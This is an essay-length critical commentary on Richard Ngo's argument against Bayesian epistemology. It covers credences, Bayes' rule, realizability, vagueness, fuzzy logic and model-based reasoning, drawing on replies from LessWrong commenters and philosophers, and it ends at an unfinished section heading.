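# Richard Ngo's "Why I'm not a Bayesian": models, degrees of truth and agency

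## The Bayesian ideal and where Ngo says it stops working

Richard Ngo's *Why I'm not a Bayesian* is an essay on how to reason under uncertainty. Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, published it on 6 October 2024 on his blog and on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long taken Bayesian reasoning for granted. He argues that ideal reasoning means building models of the world and judging each model as a whole by how close it comes to the truth, rather than assigning probabilities to claims that are each simply true or false.

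Ngo criticises Bayesian epistemology, a theory of what beliefs should be like and how they should change. He does not object here to Bayesian statistics, a set of tools for analysing data. In "Realism about rationality" (2018), he had already questioned the assumption that a simple, precise theory of ideal reasoning exists, and in "Against strong bayesianism" (2020) he denied that a perfect Bayesian is a useful guide to how people or advanced AI systems think.

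### Five claims

Ngo breaks Bayesian epistemology into five claims about how one should ideally reason:

1. Beliefs concern propositions, and every proposition is either true or false.
2. The reasoner gives each proposition a credence, a number from 0 to 1.
3. The credence measures that reasoner's own degree of belief, so two sensible people may hold different ones.
4. At any one time the credences obey the axioms of probability.
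5. When evidence arrives, the reasoner changes the credences by Bayes' rule.

The axioms are modest. In the version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* (2015), probabilities run from 0 to 1, a logical truth gets 1, and if two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their separate probabilities. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow must therefore have 0.3 in no rain. Bayes' rule then gives the new credence in a hypothesis H after learning evidence E:

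$$P(H \mid E) = P(H) \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E)}$$

Here P(E | H) is how strongly H led one to expect the evidence, and P(E) is how strongly one expected it overall.

Ngo's example is guessing whether a stranger's name is Mark. Suppose that 1 person in 200 is named Mark, that all Marks are men, and that half of all people are men. Before you learn anything about the stranger, the right credence is 0.5%. Then you learn that the stranger is a man. P(E | H) is 1 and P(E) is one half, so the rule doubles the credence to 1%. Bayesians call this one "bit" of evidence because it rules out half of the possibilities. If a quarter of men have first names of one syllable, learning that the stranger is one of them gives two more bits and raises the credence to 4%. Going from the original 0.5% to certainty takes fewer than eight bits in total.

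### The case for the ideal

Bayesianism is appealing partly because one short equation accounts for several things that scientists already believed about evidence. When a theory entails a result, P(E | H) is 1, so the rule divides the credence in the theory by the prior credence in the result. A result with a prior credence of 50% therefore doubles the credence in the theory, and one with a prior credence of 5% multiplies it by twenty. This is why a successful surprising prediction counts for so much. In a famous example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, observers at the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919 saw gravity bend starlight, as Einstein had predicted. Physicists had not expected this, and they took it as strong confirmation of his theory.

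The Dutch book argument gives another reason to accept the axioms. It treats a credence as a betting price, so someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains. If they also have a credence of 0.6 in no rain, a bookmaker can sell them a ticket on each outcome for a total of $1.20 and pay out exactly one dollar whatever the weather. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, which the bettor finds acceptable individually but which together guarantee a loss. People are vulnerable to a Dutch book if and only if their credences violate the axioms. A similar argument supports updating by Bayes' rule. If you know in advance what you might learn and plan to respond in some other way, a bookmaker who knows your plan can guarantee that you lose money.

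One can dispute the step from credences to prices, since a cautious person may decline to bet at all. Even if the argument works, it establishes only that credences should be consistent, which doesn't make them accurate. It also starts from a list of propositions to bet on, with no account of where the list comes from.

People who hold the Bayesian ideal admit that nobody can compute it, but they claim that it explains whatever success people have. *Against strong bayesianism* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, as saying that the failures and successes of whatever approximation you use "will be explainable in terms of Bayesian probability theory".

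### What the rivals give up

Most of the alternatives that Ngo surveys keep true-or-false propositions but reject another part of the Bayesian ideal. Traditional epistemologists do without credences and ask only whether a person knows something. Frequentists keep numerical probabilities but treat them as objective, so the probability of heads is a fact about the coin, namely the share of heads in a long run of tosses. In logical induction, a kind of market sets the credences, which don't have to obey the probability axioms at every moment and only approach consistency in the long run.

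That retreat is a response to the problem of logical omniscience. The probability axioms tie together the credences of all logically related claims. A reasoner who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore also be certain of every theorem, including those nobody has proved yet, which is impossible for anyone with finite time to think.

Ngo misstates this demand when he writes that a statement's logical implications must all get the same credence. That is true of logically equivalent claims, but a mere implication must get *at least* as much credence as the statement that implies it, and may get far more. In the example above, "the stranger is a Mark" implies "the stranger is a man", yet the credences are 1 in 200 and 1 in 2. The rule follows because if A implies B, then A is equivalent to "A and B", which can't be more probable than B. Ngo's point still holds, because a reasoner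 has to know which statements imply which to keep their credences in the right order.

Radical probabilists keep the probability axioms but don't insist that every update follow Bayes' rule. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who developed the view, pointed out that glimpsing a cloth by candlelight can raise your credence that it is green without making you certain of any proposition that the rule could use as evidence. Ngo motivates the view differently, on the grounds that further thought can uncover new implications of old beliefs. But *Radical Probabilism*, a LessWrong post on Jeffrey's philosophy, finds no sign that limits on thinking time motivated him, and attributes his view to a wish to generalize and a refusal to accept unjustified assumptions.

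Ngo thinks that none of these solves the real problem. He rejects the first claim, that every proposition is either true or false, mainly because he thinks that truth comes in degrees and that good reasoning works with models.

### The theory nobody has thought of

The essay also argues, independently of those two reasons, that Bayes' rule shifts credence among hypotheses somebody has already formulated but doesn't help anyone formulate them.

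Ngo quips that if every PhD in fundamental physics had contributed even one usable bit of evidence about how to unify quantum physics with general relativity, physicists would have solved quantum gravity many times over. The arithmetic supports him, since eight bits are enough to find someone named Mark, and a thousand would single out one theory from 2^1000, or about 10^301, candidates. Because physicists had not solved the problem, Ngo infers that almost all the work of science must consist in constructing sophisticated models, a task on which he thinks Bayesians have almost nothing to offer.

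That inference is too quick, because bits of evidence add up only when they are independent. A stranger who tells you his name is Mark gives you a lot of evidence, but repeating it a minute later adds almost none. Much of the evidence in fundamental physics is similarly redundant. Thousands of experiments have confirmed quantum theory and general relativity under the conditions that laboratories and telescopes can reach. Any serious candidate for a unified theory has to match both theories under those conditions, so those experiments can't help us choose between candidates. Physicists already have candidates, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, so a Bayesian can explain the impasse as a shortage of evidence that distinguishes between them.

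General relativity itself would have been a better example for Ngo. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Updating on this evidence could not have raised anyone's credence in general relativity until Einstein formulated the theory in 1915, because before then nobody had it as a hypothesis.

A determined Bayesian will answer that the list of hypotheses was too short. Solomonoff induction, an ideal procedure that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, starts with every computable theory on the list. Each computer program counts as a hypothesis about the stream of observations. A program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length, so short programs matter most. The procedure discards programs whose output disagrees with the observations and predicts the next observation from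 the weighted predictions of those that remain. If some program does generate the observations, it is on the list from the start and no evidence will ever remove it. But nobody can run the procedure, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce an output.

Ngo replies that this is so unlike anything a realistic agent could do that we should think of it as a different activity that happens to reach the same answers in the infinite limit. He had made the case at more length in *Against strong bayesianism*, using the philosopher Ned Block's Blockhead, a hypothetical machine that consists of one gigantic lookup table. If the table held the best action for every possible sequence of inputs over the next million years, the machine would behave like a superintelligence, but studying it would teach us nothing about thinking, since all it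 does is look things up. Ngo sees the Solomonoff inductor in the same way, because it simulates every possible universe, which differs in kind from what physicists do. Copying the inductor literally would also be a mistake. You would have to entertain every sceptical fantasy that came to mind, and you could stop testing theories by predicting results in advance, because an ideal Bayesian does equally well by updating on the results afterwards.

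A commenter on the earlier post compared the Solomonoff inductor to the Carnot engine, the most efficient heat engine that thermodynamics permits. Nobody can build one, yet every good engine designer knows about it. This is a fair defence of having unreachable ideals, but it makes the inductor seem more useful than it is. Engineers can use Carnot's formula to calculate the greatest possible efficiency between two temperatures and compare it with the measured efficiency of a real engine. Physicists can't work out what a Solomonoff inductor would believe about quantum gravity, so they can't measure how far their own reasoning falls short of it. Ordinary reasoners can take only general advice from the inductor, such as "prefer simple hypotheses", which scientists were following long before Solomonoff.

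### A special case

Theorists call the assumption at issue realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses under consideration. It fails, for example, if a coin lands heads 70% of the time but a Bayesian considers only two possibilities, that the coin is fair and that it lands heads 90% of the time. If the Bayesian starts with equal credence in each and sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, Bayes' rule favours the fair coin by about 1,260 to 1. The Bayesian is now more than 99.9% sure of a falsehood, despite making no error in the arithmetic. This happens because the rule only compares the hypotheses under consideration with one another, and the fair coin fits the tosses better than the 90% coin does.

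*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) addresses this problem with an "open-minded" Bayesianism, which adds a catch-all hypothesis for everything nobody has thought of yet. When someone invents a new theory, the reasoner takes its credence from the catch-all and keeps the ratios between the older theories' credences unchanged. Our Bayesian with the coin would then hold some credence in reserve, which is an improvement. But it is hard to decide how much to reserve, or to work out what the catch-all predicts about the next toss, and the invention of the new theory still happens outside the model.

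Ngo concludes that Bayesianism describes a special case of good reasoning. It applies where people have already constructed all the relevant hypotheses, one is exactly true, the others are all equally false, and people only need to decide between them. He thinks it is useful there, for instance as a framework for bets and prediction markets, and its success gives him hope that someone can formalize the general case too. The examples of the coin and Mercury's orbit support the claim that Bayesianism needs a complete list of hypotheses, but not the claim that theories outside the special case are *partly* true, which needs the separate argument about degrees of truth.

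At least one critic came to mostly agree with Ngo about the complete list. Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of ideal agents, first objected that observations are pretty solidly true or false, and that this is enough for probability theory to make useful statements about models. In a later comment under the essay, Wyeth was less confident that realizability (the truth being among the agent's hypotheses) ever holds for an agent that is part of the universe it reasons about. Wyeth still endorsed the Bayesian approach in many cases, particularly where one can write down a reasonable class of hypotheses that contains the truth, which is close to Ngo's special case.

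### How sure can anyone be about superintelligence?

Ngo concludes that nobody should be very confident about complex domains that nobody has sophisticated models of, such as superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). He thinks overconfidence comes partly from the idea that "strong evidence is common".

The phrase is the title of a 2021 post by Mark Xu, who starts from his own name. The odds that a given stranger is a Mark Xu are, generously, one to a million. Yet once he has introduced himself, most people would happily bet at 20 to 1 that his driver's license agrees. His few words must have shifted the odds by a factor of 20 million, or roughly 24 bits. A Wikipedia page that names a country's capital is similarly powerful, and so is somebody's remark that they can juggle. Xu then reaches for less familiar ground and suggests that it might be easy to find enough evidence to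 think yourself among the top 1% of stock traders. (He asks for odds of 200 to 1 to be half sure of it. From a starting point of 1 to 99, 99 to 1 would do.)

The arithmetic about the name is correct, and it shows that sensible credences can be far from 50%. But an introduction is strong evidence only because we know so much about introductions. People know their own names and seldom lie about them, so anyone can estimate how rarely a person who isn't Mark Xu would claim to be. Nobody has a comparable record of superintelligent systems, so estimates of how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis are about as uncertain as the conclusion they are meant to support.

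A Bayesian can put that caution into numbers. Suppose that an argument about AI justifies 99.9% confidence if its assumptions are sound and leaves you at 50% if they are not, and that you give the assumptions a 90% chance of being sound. Your overall confidence is then about 95%, so the Bayesian framework can account for doubt about a model. Ngo would question the 90%. He complains that Bayesians have no principled way to separate credences based on deep, rigorous models from those based on vague speculation. He regards the speculative ones as subject to "Knightian uncertainty", the economist Frank Knight's term for uncertainty that nobody can meaningfully measure.

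Raymond Douglas, commenting on the essay, agreed that loosely defined predictions cause problems, especially in discussions of AI risk. But Douglas did not find it obvious that this justified using Knightian uncertainty rather than something like infra-Bayesianism, a theory that works with sets of probability distributions and guards against the worst of them. Douglas also did not think it obviously followed that nobody can be confident about superintelligence, though that might be true for other reasons. Ngo's warning against high confidence is also hard to state as a rule, because some high confidence is unavoidable and Ngo gives no test for which claims the warning covers. For example, anyone who divides the future of AI into ten mutually exclusive scenarios must give at least one of them a credence of 10% or less, and so be at least 90% confident that it won't happen.

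Other commenters agreed with Ngo about how people argue in practice. Sarah Constantin pointed out that applying Bayes' theorem in an argument requires a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities that everyone involved accepts, which disputed questions seldom have. Her example was a debate that the company Rootclaim organized over whether COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory. The participants did quantify the evidence, but this took a lot of preparation, and the debate showed how heavily the answer depended on prior assumptions that lay outside it. Another commenter, romeostevensit, added that communities double-count evidence. If one person's speculative credence circulates and comes back as the opinion of five people, it looks like five independent pieces of evidence when it is only one. The calculation about physics PhDs also goes wrong because its evidence isn't independent.

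Ruby, who selected the essay for wider attention on LessWrong, called its description of the gaps in Bayesianism technically correct. But Ruby did not think the gaps undermine the way people on the forum use Bayesian ideas, because they already think more in rough hypotheses than in strict propositions and can spell out a vague term when a bet depends on it. Ruby found the essay's claim about confidence new and interesting. As Ruby read it, people should not be very sure of anything that takes heavy processing of the evidence, however much strong evidence they technically have, because they are not that good at the processing. Ruby did not say whether the claim was right, and noted that people would still have to judge when the evidence is conclusive without complicated processing.

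## Whether vagueness is a kind of uncertainty

Three of Ngo's four reasons for thinking that truth comes in degrees are vagueness, approximation and context. Vague concepts such as "large", "quiet" or "happy" have no sharp boundary. No exact weight separates large dogs from the rest, so "that dog is large" seems truer of a Great Dane than of a Labrador. Approximations can be true enough for a given purpose. If Ngo says that a shop is 500 metres from his house, he is right for most purposes even if a surveyor would measure 503. Truth also depends on context, as in an example Ngo takes from the writer David Chapman. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is, but can't find it because it is in the cells of an eggplant.

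His last reason is nonsense. "There's a tiger in my house" is false, and adding a "not" makes it true. Adding a "not" to "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the linguist Noam Chomsky's example of a grammatical but meaningless sentence, just produces more nonsense. Ngo thinks that nonsense comes in degrees as well, because a metaphor means less than a concrete claim but isn't gibberish. (A commenter called localdeity replied that Chomsky's sentence is true, since there are no colorless green ideas and so all of them sleep furiously. By that reasoning, Ngo answered, dragons are attacking Paris.)

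People usually represent degrees of truth by numbers from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and fuzzy logic is a set of rules for calculating with them. Ngo does not adopt it. He thinks it has few of the appealing properties of classical logic, and that a single scale may be too simple for four different phenomena. He also doesn't claim to know what would make a statement 70% true instead of 60%. When he reviewed his essay about a year later, he regretted opening with degrees of truth, because readers thought he was mainly defending fuzzy truth-values when he cared more about models. Degrees of truth still matter to his argument, because if Bayesians can treat vagueness as one more thing to be uncertain about, they can keep the claim that every proposition is either true or false, and Ngo has to rest his case on models alone.

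### One sentence, many readings

In the most upvoted comment under Ngo's essay, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth agreed that Ngo was pointing to good problems but called fuzzy truth values "a step in the wrong direction". "Large" has several interpretations, and people choose between them by context, which is why a large mouse is smaller than a small elephant. Giving "it's large" a truth-value of 0.7 leaves out the interesting part, which is how people know which interpretation to use. With the shop, you want to know how many metres off the figure is, rather than its degree of truth.

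Wentworth said much the same about the eggplant and the green ideas. A number for how much a sentence depends on context, or for how much sense it makes, doesn't explain how people find the right context or how sentences get their meanings. He compared it to studying a neural network by measuring how many unrelated things each neuron responds to, which does little to help anyone understand the network.

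Wentworth's alternative follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that a proposition has a probability only within some model of the world. The listener's model can include the meaning of the speaker's words as a latent variable, which the listener infers but never observes directly. Wentworth conceded that Bayesianism explains almost nothing about how people do this well, and claimed only that it doesn't hinder them.

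*Evaluating the truth of statements in a world of ambiguous language*, a LessWrong post written in reply to Ngo, gives an example of how to calculate the probability that an ambiguous sentence is true. Suppose you see a man underwater and a sentence that means "the man is sinking" in English but "the man is pensive" in (rather broken) German. If you are 90% sure that the sentence is English, 95% sure that he is sinking and 30% sure that he is pensive, the probability that the sentence is true is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 89%. The same method works for the shop, where "500 metres" might mean accurate to within one metre or to within fifty. The narrow reading becomes more likely if the speaker is holding a laser rangefinder.

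This handles ambiguity well, but vagueness is different. *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) describes vagueness as a deficiency of meaning, whereas an ambiguous word has more than one meaning. Even if you know that a speaker means a river bank, not a financial one, you still can't say exactly where the bank stops and the field begins. One could treat "bank" as ambiguous between a million precise boundaries, but as a commenter called cubefox objected, that is an unnatural description of a word that seems to have one blurry meaning.

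Cubefox had raised a similar point under the essay, and Wentworth replied that blurry categories are not the same as blurry truth. Bayesians model a category as a cluster of similar things and calculate the probability that a new object belongs to it. But that probability can differ from how well the object fits. You can be certain that a penguin is a bird and still think it a poor example of one. Another commenter, Benaya Koren, pointed out that this difference matters for prediction. Even when an object almost surely belongs to a cluster, its distance from the centre in the features you have measured can affect how uncertain you should be about its other features.

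### Uncertainty that no fact would remove

Ngo replied to Wentworth with a story about a friend who says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. Ngo asks whether "extinct" covers a future where genetic engineering has turned humans into a different species, or one where everybody has been uploaded to a computer or frozen for later revival. The friend has never thought about these cases, and Ngo concludes that there is no fact about whether the original claim included them. Likewise, for the shop, an error of ten kilometres is clearly too large and an error of one metre is fine, but even a complete description of the speaker's brain might not yield a correct threshold between them.

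Wentworth accepted this. He treated the meaning of the friend's sentence as a latent variable, S, and said that the mathematics allows S to stay uncertain even for a reasoner who knows the complete physical state of the world. When Ngo asked what would resolve the remaining uncertainty, Wentworth said that nothing would and gave the example of temperature in an ideal gas.

In the simplest version, n particles move along a line. The model treats their velocities as random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, whose variance is proportional to the temperature T. Someone who knows every velocity can estimate T from the average of their squares, but a range of temperatures could have produced the same velocities. For large n, the uncertainty that remains, as a fraction of T, is about

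$$\frac{\sigma_T}{T} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With 200 particles the margin is 10%, so a reasoner who knows everything about this small world can say only that the temperature is, for example, 300 kelvin give or take 30. The margin falls to 1% with 20,000 particles and would be a few parts in a trillion for a litre of air, but it never reaches zero.

So Wentworth is right about the mathematics, but it's harder to say what the remaining uncertainty is about. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, raised this question in response to *Evaluating the truth of statements in a world of ambiguous language*. If Demski says something is 500 metres away, he will count himself right if the distance is 500.001 metres and wrong if it is 10 metres. Somewhere in between, he would say that his claim was vague, and he doesn't think there is a fact about the precise range he meant. If there is no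 such fact, what truth is the probability about?

Wentworth had already said that the variables in a Bayesian's model don't have to stand for anything in the world. They can still be useful, as S is for predicting what the friend will say when somebody mentions uploading. But it is strange to have a credence in a variable with no true value, at least on the definition that Ngo was attacking, where a credence is a degree of belief that something is *true*. The lack of a true value also causes trouble for the Dutch book argument, which treats credences as betting prices. If everyone has been uploaded a century from now, nobody can say whether a one-dollar ticket on "humanity will be extinct" pays. The two sides could agree on a payout of 60 cents, but then they would be treating the claim as partly true.

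Some philosophers do think there is always a fact about whether a vague word applies. Epistemicists, most famously Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot locate, so one particular hair makes the difference between bald and not bald. In *Vagueness is rational under uncertainty*, Frazee and Beaver similarly hold that a person either exceeds the threshold for "tall" or doesn't, and that speakers have to estimate where it is. If they are right, vagueness is a kind of uncertainty. But then there must have been a definite answer about how the friend's words applied to uploading, even though neither the friend nor anyone else had decided on one.

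*Pragmatic reasoning and semantic convention* compared theories of adjectives such as "long" with people's judgments in experiments. It found that Bayesian accounts were better at modelling what people thought a speaker was communicating than at modelling when they thought the sentence was true. A listener is uncertain about what a speaker has in mind, and Wentworth's latent variable describes that uncertainty well. It describes Ngo's friend less well, because the friend isn't in doubt about a hidden meaning and would have to decide what to mean.

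### Is the Earth a sphere?

In his review, Ngo objected that vagueness and uncertainty can't be the same thing, because uncertainty follows the laws of probability and vagueness doesn't. Suppose Wentworth expresses the vagueness of "sphere" by giving "the Earth is a sphere" a credence of between 0.8 and 0.9. Every point on the surface of a sphere is, by definition, equally far from its centre, so under the probability axioms Wentworth must give at least as much credence to "every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre". But that claim is plainly false, because the Earth has mountains and its radius is about 21 kilometres greater at the equator than at the poles.

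A Bayesian can reply that "sphere" changes meaning between the premises. The Earth is a sphere only in a loose sense, and in that sense it's not true that all points on a sphere's surface are equally far from the centre. So no single reading makes both premises true. If the loose reading has a probability of 0.85, then "the Earth is a sphere" gets 0.85, the supposed definition gets 0.15, and the conclusion gets 0, which the axioms permit. The definition looks certain because people read "sphere" strictly in a sentence from geometry.

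Ngo expected clever replies like this and doubted that they would address the core issue. But catching a word that changes its meaning partway through an argument is one of the oldest techniques in logic, and his own diagnosis was similar. He wrote in the original essay that rephrasing a claim in logically equivalent terms can change its implicit context, and so how true it seems.

The example is just as much a problem for fuzzy logic. Under its usual rules, "if A then B" is completely true only when B is at least as true as A. So if "the Earth is a sphere" is 0.85 true and the definition of a sphere is completely true, "every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre" must be at least 0.85 true. Replacing credences with degrees of truth therefore doesn't block the inference. Ngo's own solution is to judge the spherical model as a whole instead of scoring the sentences separately.

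Another idea in the review seems more promising. Ngo suggests that a person is uncertain *within* a fixed way of using language, whereas vagueness arises when people could also change the language, to coordinate with one another or among the parts of their own minds. This fits the friend with the prediction about extinction, who has to choose how to use the word "extinct". Ngo had not yet formalized the idea, though he hoped to.

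### The Liar

Demski gave another argument for fuzzy truth in a comment under Ngo's essay. A reasoner who thinks about the accuracy of its own beliefs must be able to call its own sentences true or false. This leads to the Liar paradox, in which the sentence "this sentence is false" is false if it is true and true if it is false.

Adding a third truth-value, 1/2, and giving it to the Liar doesn't solve the problem, because "this sentence is either false or half true" then leads to a similar contradiction. If it is true, it must be false or half true, and if it is either of those, it is true. Demski responds by allowing every value from 0 to 1, as in the logic of the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, where the negation of a sentence with value v has the value 1 − v. The Liar is its own negation, so v = 1 − v, which gives v = 1/2.

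The same method works for any sentence whose value depends *continuously* on itself, meaning without sudden jumps. Let f(v) be the value the sentence would have to take if its value were v. A value v is consistent if f(v) = v. Since f(0) can't be less than 0 and f(1) can't be more than 1, the graph of f starts on or above the diagonal line where f(v) = v and ends on or below it. The graph has no breaks, so it must meet the line somewhere.

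A commenter called ProgramCrafter tried "this sentence is less than completely true". Here f jumps from 1 to 0 when v reaches 1, so the curve never meets the line. Demski replied that the logic excludes such sentences, and that it must do so to stay consistent. On his view truth is itself vague, so anything that applies to complete truth also applies almost as strongly to values very near it. Cubefox later objected that a logician can ban "exactly false" from a formal language but not from English. Demski granted that every solution to these paradoxes involves something counterintuitive. He pointed to the philosopher Hartry Field's *Saving Truth from Paradox*, which develops a more complicated logic with an endless series of ever stronger versions of "definitely".

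This is a reasonable argument for values between true and false, but it doesn't help Ngo much, because scientists and forecasters almost never argue about claims that refer to their own truth. Extending it from the Liar paradox to vague words like "bald" requires Field's further claim that both involve the same kind of vagueness. Wentworth agreed that self-reference calls for fuzzy truth values in some sense, but he expected the result to look basically Bayesian for Ngo's purposes, and Demski agreed with him.

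### Bald and not bald

Łukasiewicz's rules treat "and" differently from probability theory. They give "A and B" the smaller of the values of A and B. This rule is clearly wrong for probability. A fair coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads and 1/2 of landing tails, so the rule would give a probability of 1/2 to its landing both on one toss, which is impossible. Copeland and Proudfoot point out that Łukasiewicz took his numbers to be degrees of probability, and that Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, later reinterpreted them as degrees of truth.

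It isn't obviously better as a rule for truth. If "Bob is bald" is half true, so is "Bob is not bald", and the rule makes "Bob is bald and not bald" half true as well. Some people accept that, but Iacona and Iaquinto's *Quantitative supervaluationism* (2025) repeats an example of Williamson's that is harder to accept. A man drifting off to sleep is at some moment as much awake as asleep, so the rule makes "he is awake and he is asleep" half true, even though being awake excludes being asleep.

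The philosopher Dorothy Edgington therefore kept degrees of truth but dropped the rule. In *Vagueness by degrees* (1997), she assigns each vague sentence a "verity", its closeness to clear truth, and argues that verities have the same structure as probabilities. So Ngo's claim that vagueness breaks the laws of probability is far from settled.

Decock and Douven (2017) complain that Edgington never explains why verities should behave like probabilities. Iacona and Iaquinto offer an explanation, in which they give a weight to each acceptable way of making a vague word precise and add up the weights of those that make the sentence true. Suppose all cutoffs for "tall" between 170 and 190 centimetres are equally acceptable. Tek, at 178 centimetres, is tall on 40% of the cutoffs, and Tim, at 179, on 45%. No cutoff makes Tek tall and Tim not tall, so that combination gets 0, as it should, since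 Tim is taller. The usual fuzzy rule would give it 0.40. "Bald and not bald" also gets 0, because it is false at every cutoff.

Wentworth would get the same numbers by treating the cutoff as a latent variable uniformly distributed between 170 and 190. But this doesn't make vagueness a kind of uncertainty, because other quantities follow the same arithmetic. The share of a wall painted red also obeys the probability axioms, and it isn't a degree of uncertainty. Iacona and Iaquinto offer two readings of their formula, one as a measure of truth and the other as a measure of how far it is rational to accept a sentence, and they note that a highly acceptable sentence may be completely false.

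Edgington's theory gives an elegant account of the sorites paradox, in which many harmless steps lead to an absurd conclusion. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, describes a row of 4,000 men. The first is seven feet tall, and each of the others is a hundredth of an inch shorter than the man before. At every step, it seems undeniable that we don't have a tall man followed by one who isn't tall. Yet if we accept all 3,999 steps, we must conclude that the last man, who is under four feet, is tall. According to Edgington, each step falls short of clear truth by the tiny drop in verity from one man to the next. These drops average 0.00025 and add up to 1 over the whole row, which is enough to make the conclusion completely false.

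Keefe objects that most of us never consider the steps one by one, but accept them because we accept the general principle that a hundredth of an inch can't make the difference between tall and not tall. Edgington has to give this principle a verity of 0, since every way of drawing a line violates it somewhere, so she can't explain its appeal by saying that it is nearly true. Under Łukasiewicz's rules the principle can be very nearly true, but only if it is worded with "if": if a man is tall, so is anyone a hundredth of an inch shorter. Each instance then falls short of complete truth only by the tiny drop in truth from one man to the next, and a general claim is as true as its least true instance. Worded with "and" and "not", as the steps were above, the principle would be only about half true, because halfway down the row "this man is tall and the next one isn't" is about half true.

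### What a borderline case is worth

Nicholas Smith, another philosopher, wants both kinds of degree and proposes combining them by treating a credence as the *expected* degree of truth. If Don is equally likely to be 178 centimetres tall, which makes "Don is tall" 0.4 true, or 186, which makes it 0.8 true, then your credence that he is tall should be 0.6. The proposal also handles bets on vague claims, since 60 cents would be the fair price for a ticket that pays 40 cents in the first case and 80 in the second. Smith's credences are ordinary probabilities when nothing is vague.

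However, Smith keeps the usual fuzzy rule for "and". So on Smith's view, as Williams (2011) points out in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of Smith's book on vagueness, anyone who knows that a claim is half true should be 50% confident in the conjunction of that claim and its negation. Williams finds this implausible and recommends basing degrees of truth on the different ways of making words precise. With that change, Smith's credences always obey the probability axioms, because an average of probabilities is still a probability. A Bayesian could therefore accept degrees of truth and give up only the claim that every proposition is either true or false.

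Smith wants a single number because people have to act. If a dog barks at you, you can't both back away slowly and run off screaming, whatever mixture of vagueness and ignorance lies behind your belief that it is dangerous. But *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* argues that one number isn't enough, because two rational people with the same preferences and the same combined credence can make different decisions. Suppose you want coffee and can have either a cup that is equally likely to contain coffee or tea, or a cup that you know contains a mixture halfway between them. Smith's formula gives "this is coffee" a credence of 0.5 for both cups. Most people would take the first, since it at least gives them a chance of getting what they want. Smith could answer that they want something that is *definitely* coffee, but then they need to know how much of the 0.5 comes from uncertainty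 and how much from vagueness.

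## Whether beliefs are about models, and how true a model can be

Ngo's main point is that a theory of good reasoning should be about models. He argued in his review that once it is, it's hard to avoid giving models something like degrees of truth. He uses "model" to mean a structure, usually mathematical, that describes some part of the world. A weather model might consist of variables for the temperature, pressure and humidity in many places, plus a procedure for updating them. A model of the Earth can be as simple as a sphere.

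He takes the contrast between models and propositions from the philosophy of science. On the *syntactic view*, a scientific theory is a set of sentences, its axioms. On the *semantic view*, it is the class of models for which those axioms hold. His example is the theory of projective planes, which has three axioms:

1. For any two points, exactly one line passes through both.
2. For any two lines, exactly one point lies on both.
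3. There are four points such that no line passes through more than two of them.

School geometry breaks the second axiom because parallel lines never meet. The smallest structure that satisfies all three axioms has seven points and seven lines. Number the points from 1 to 7 and let the lines be 124, 235, 346, 457, 561, 672 and 713. For example, points 1 and 6 share only line 561, and lines 124 and 346 share only point 4. The points don't have to be dots on paper, so seven people grouped in the same way into seven committees of three would also satisfy the axioms. So would infinitely many larger structures.

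### What sentences leave out

Ngo prefers models partly because much knowledge is hard to put into sentences. People have detailed mental models of their friends' personalities and of how liquids flow, but can't write most of this down. Similarly, a neural network may encode a lot of knowledge about the world, but a weight of 0.3 in the network doesn't mean that anything in the world has the value 0.3.

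Wentworth replied that these models are richer than we *know how* to express in propositions, which doesn't mean that nobody could express them. Logicians know of structures that sentences can't fully describe. For example, any axioms in standard first-order logic that are true of the whole numbers are also true of some much larger structures. Lutz's *The Syntax-Semantics Debate in the Philosophy of Science* retells the debate as a conversation in which the philosopher Frederick Suppe uses this fact to argue for the semantic view. But this limit applies only to infinite structures. A neural network is finite, so a long enough description can specify it completely, and Wentworth is right that the obstacle is practical.

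Even so, a credence in the complete description would be a poor way to judge the model. Suppose a model makes 1,000 independent predictions, each with a 99% chance of being right. The chance that they are all right is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. You can infer from this low number that the model probably makes a mistake somewhere, but not that it is excellent.

Ngo's other argument is that propositions encourage people to score one sentence at a time. This goes wrong when a rewording changes the score, as in his example of inferring that the Earth has no mountains from the claim that it is a sphere. He therefore separates claims about a model from claims about how well it fits the world. "In the spherical model, every point on the surface is equally far from the centre" is exactly true, and only the model's fit to the world comes in degrees. The spherical model is closer to the truth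 than a flat one, and it is useful for astronomical calculations but terrible for deciding where to ski.

Ngo thinks we need truth to explain why one theory can predict so many different phenomena, though some philosophers of science would talk only about usefulness. General relativity can't be fully true, because it conflicts with quantum mechanics, but he thinks it would be absurd to call it false when it describes a major part of the structure of reality. Newton's mechanics is further from the truth than general relativity, and Aristotle's is further still.

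This is close to structural realism, which Halvorson (2011), in *What scientific theories could not be*, summarises as the view that the important thing in a theory is the structure it describes. If accepting a theory meant believing in all the entities it mentions, every scientific revolution would seem to change scientists' minds about what exists. Einstein's theory doesn't include Newton's gravitational force, for instance, but Newton's equations are still a good approximation. Structural realists usually discuss how to interpret scientific theories, whereas Ngo wants an account of reasoning in general. He therefore names Karl Popper's critical rationalism as the best match. Popper held that evidence can refute a theory but never establish it, so science advances when people propose bold theories and try to refute them. Ngo thinks Popper and his most prominent advocate, the physicist David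 Deutsch, discard too much of what Bayesians got right, for example by rejecting induction.

### Are models made of propositions?

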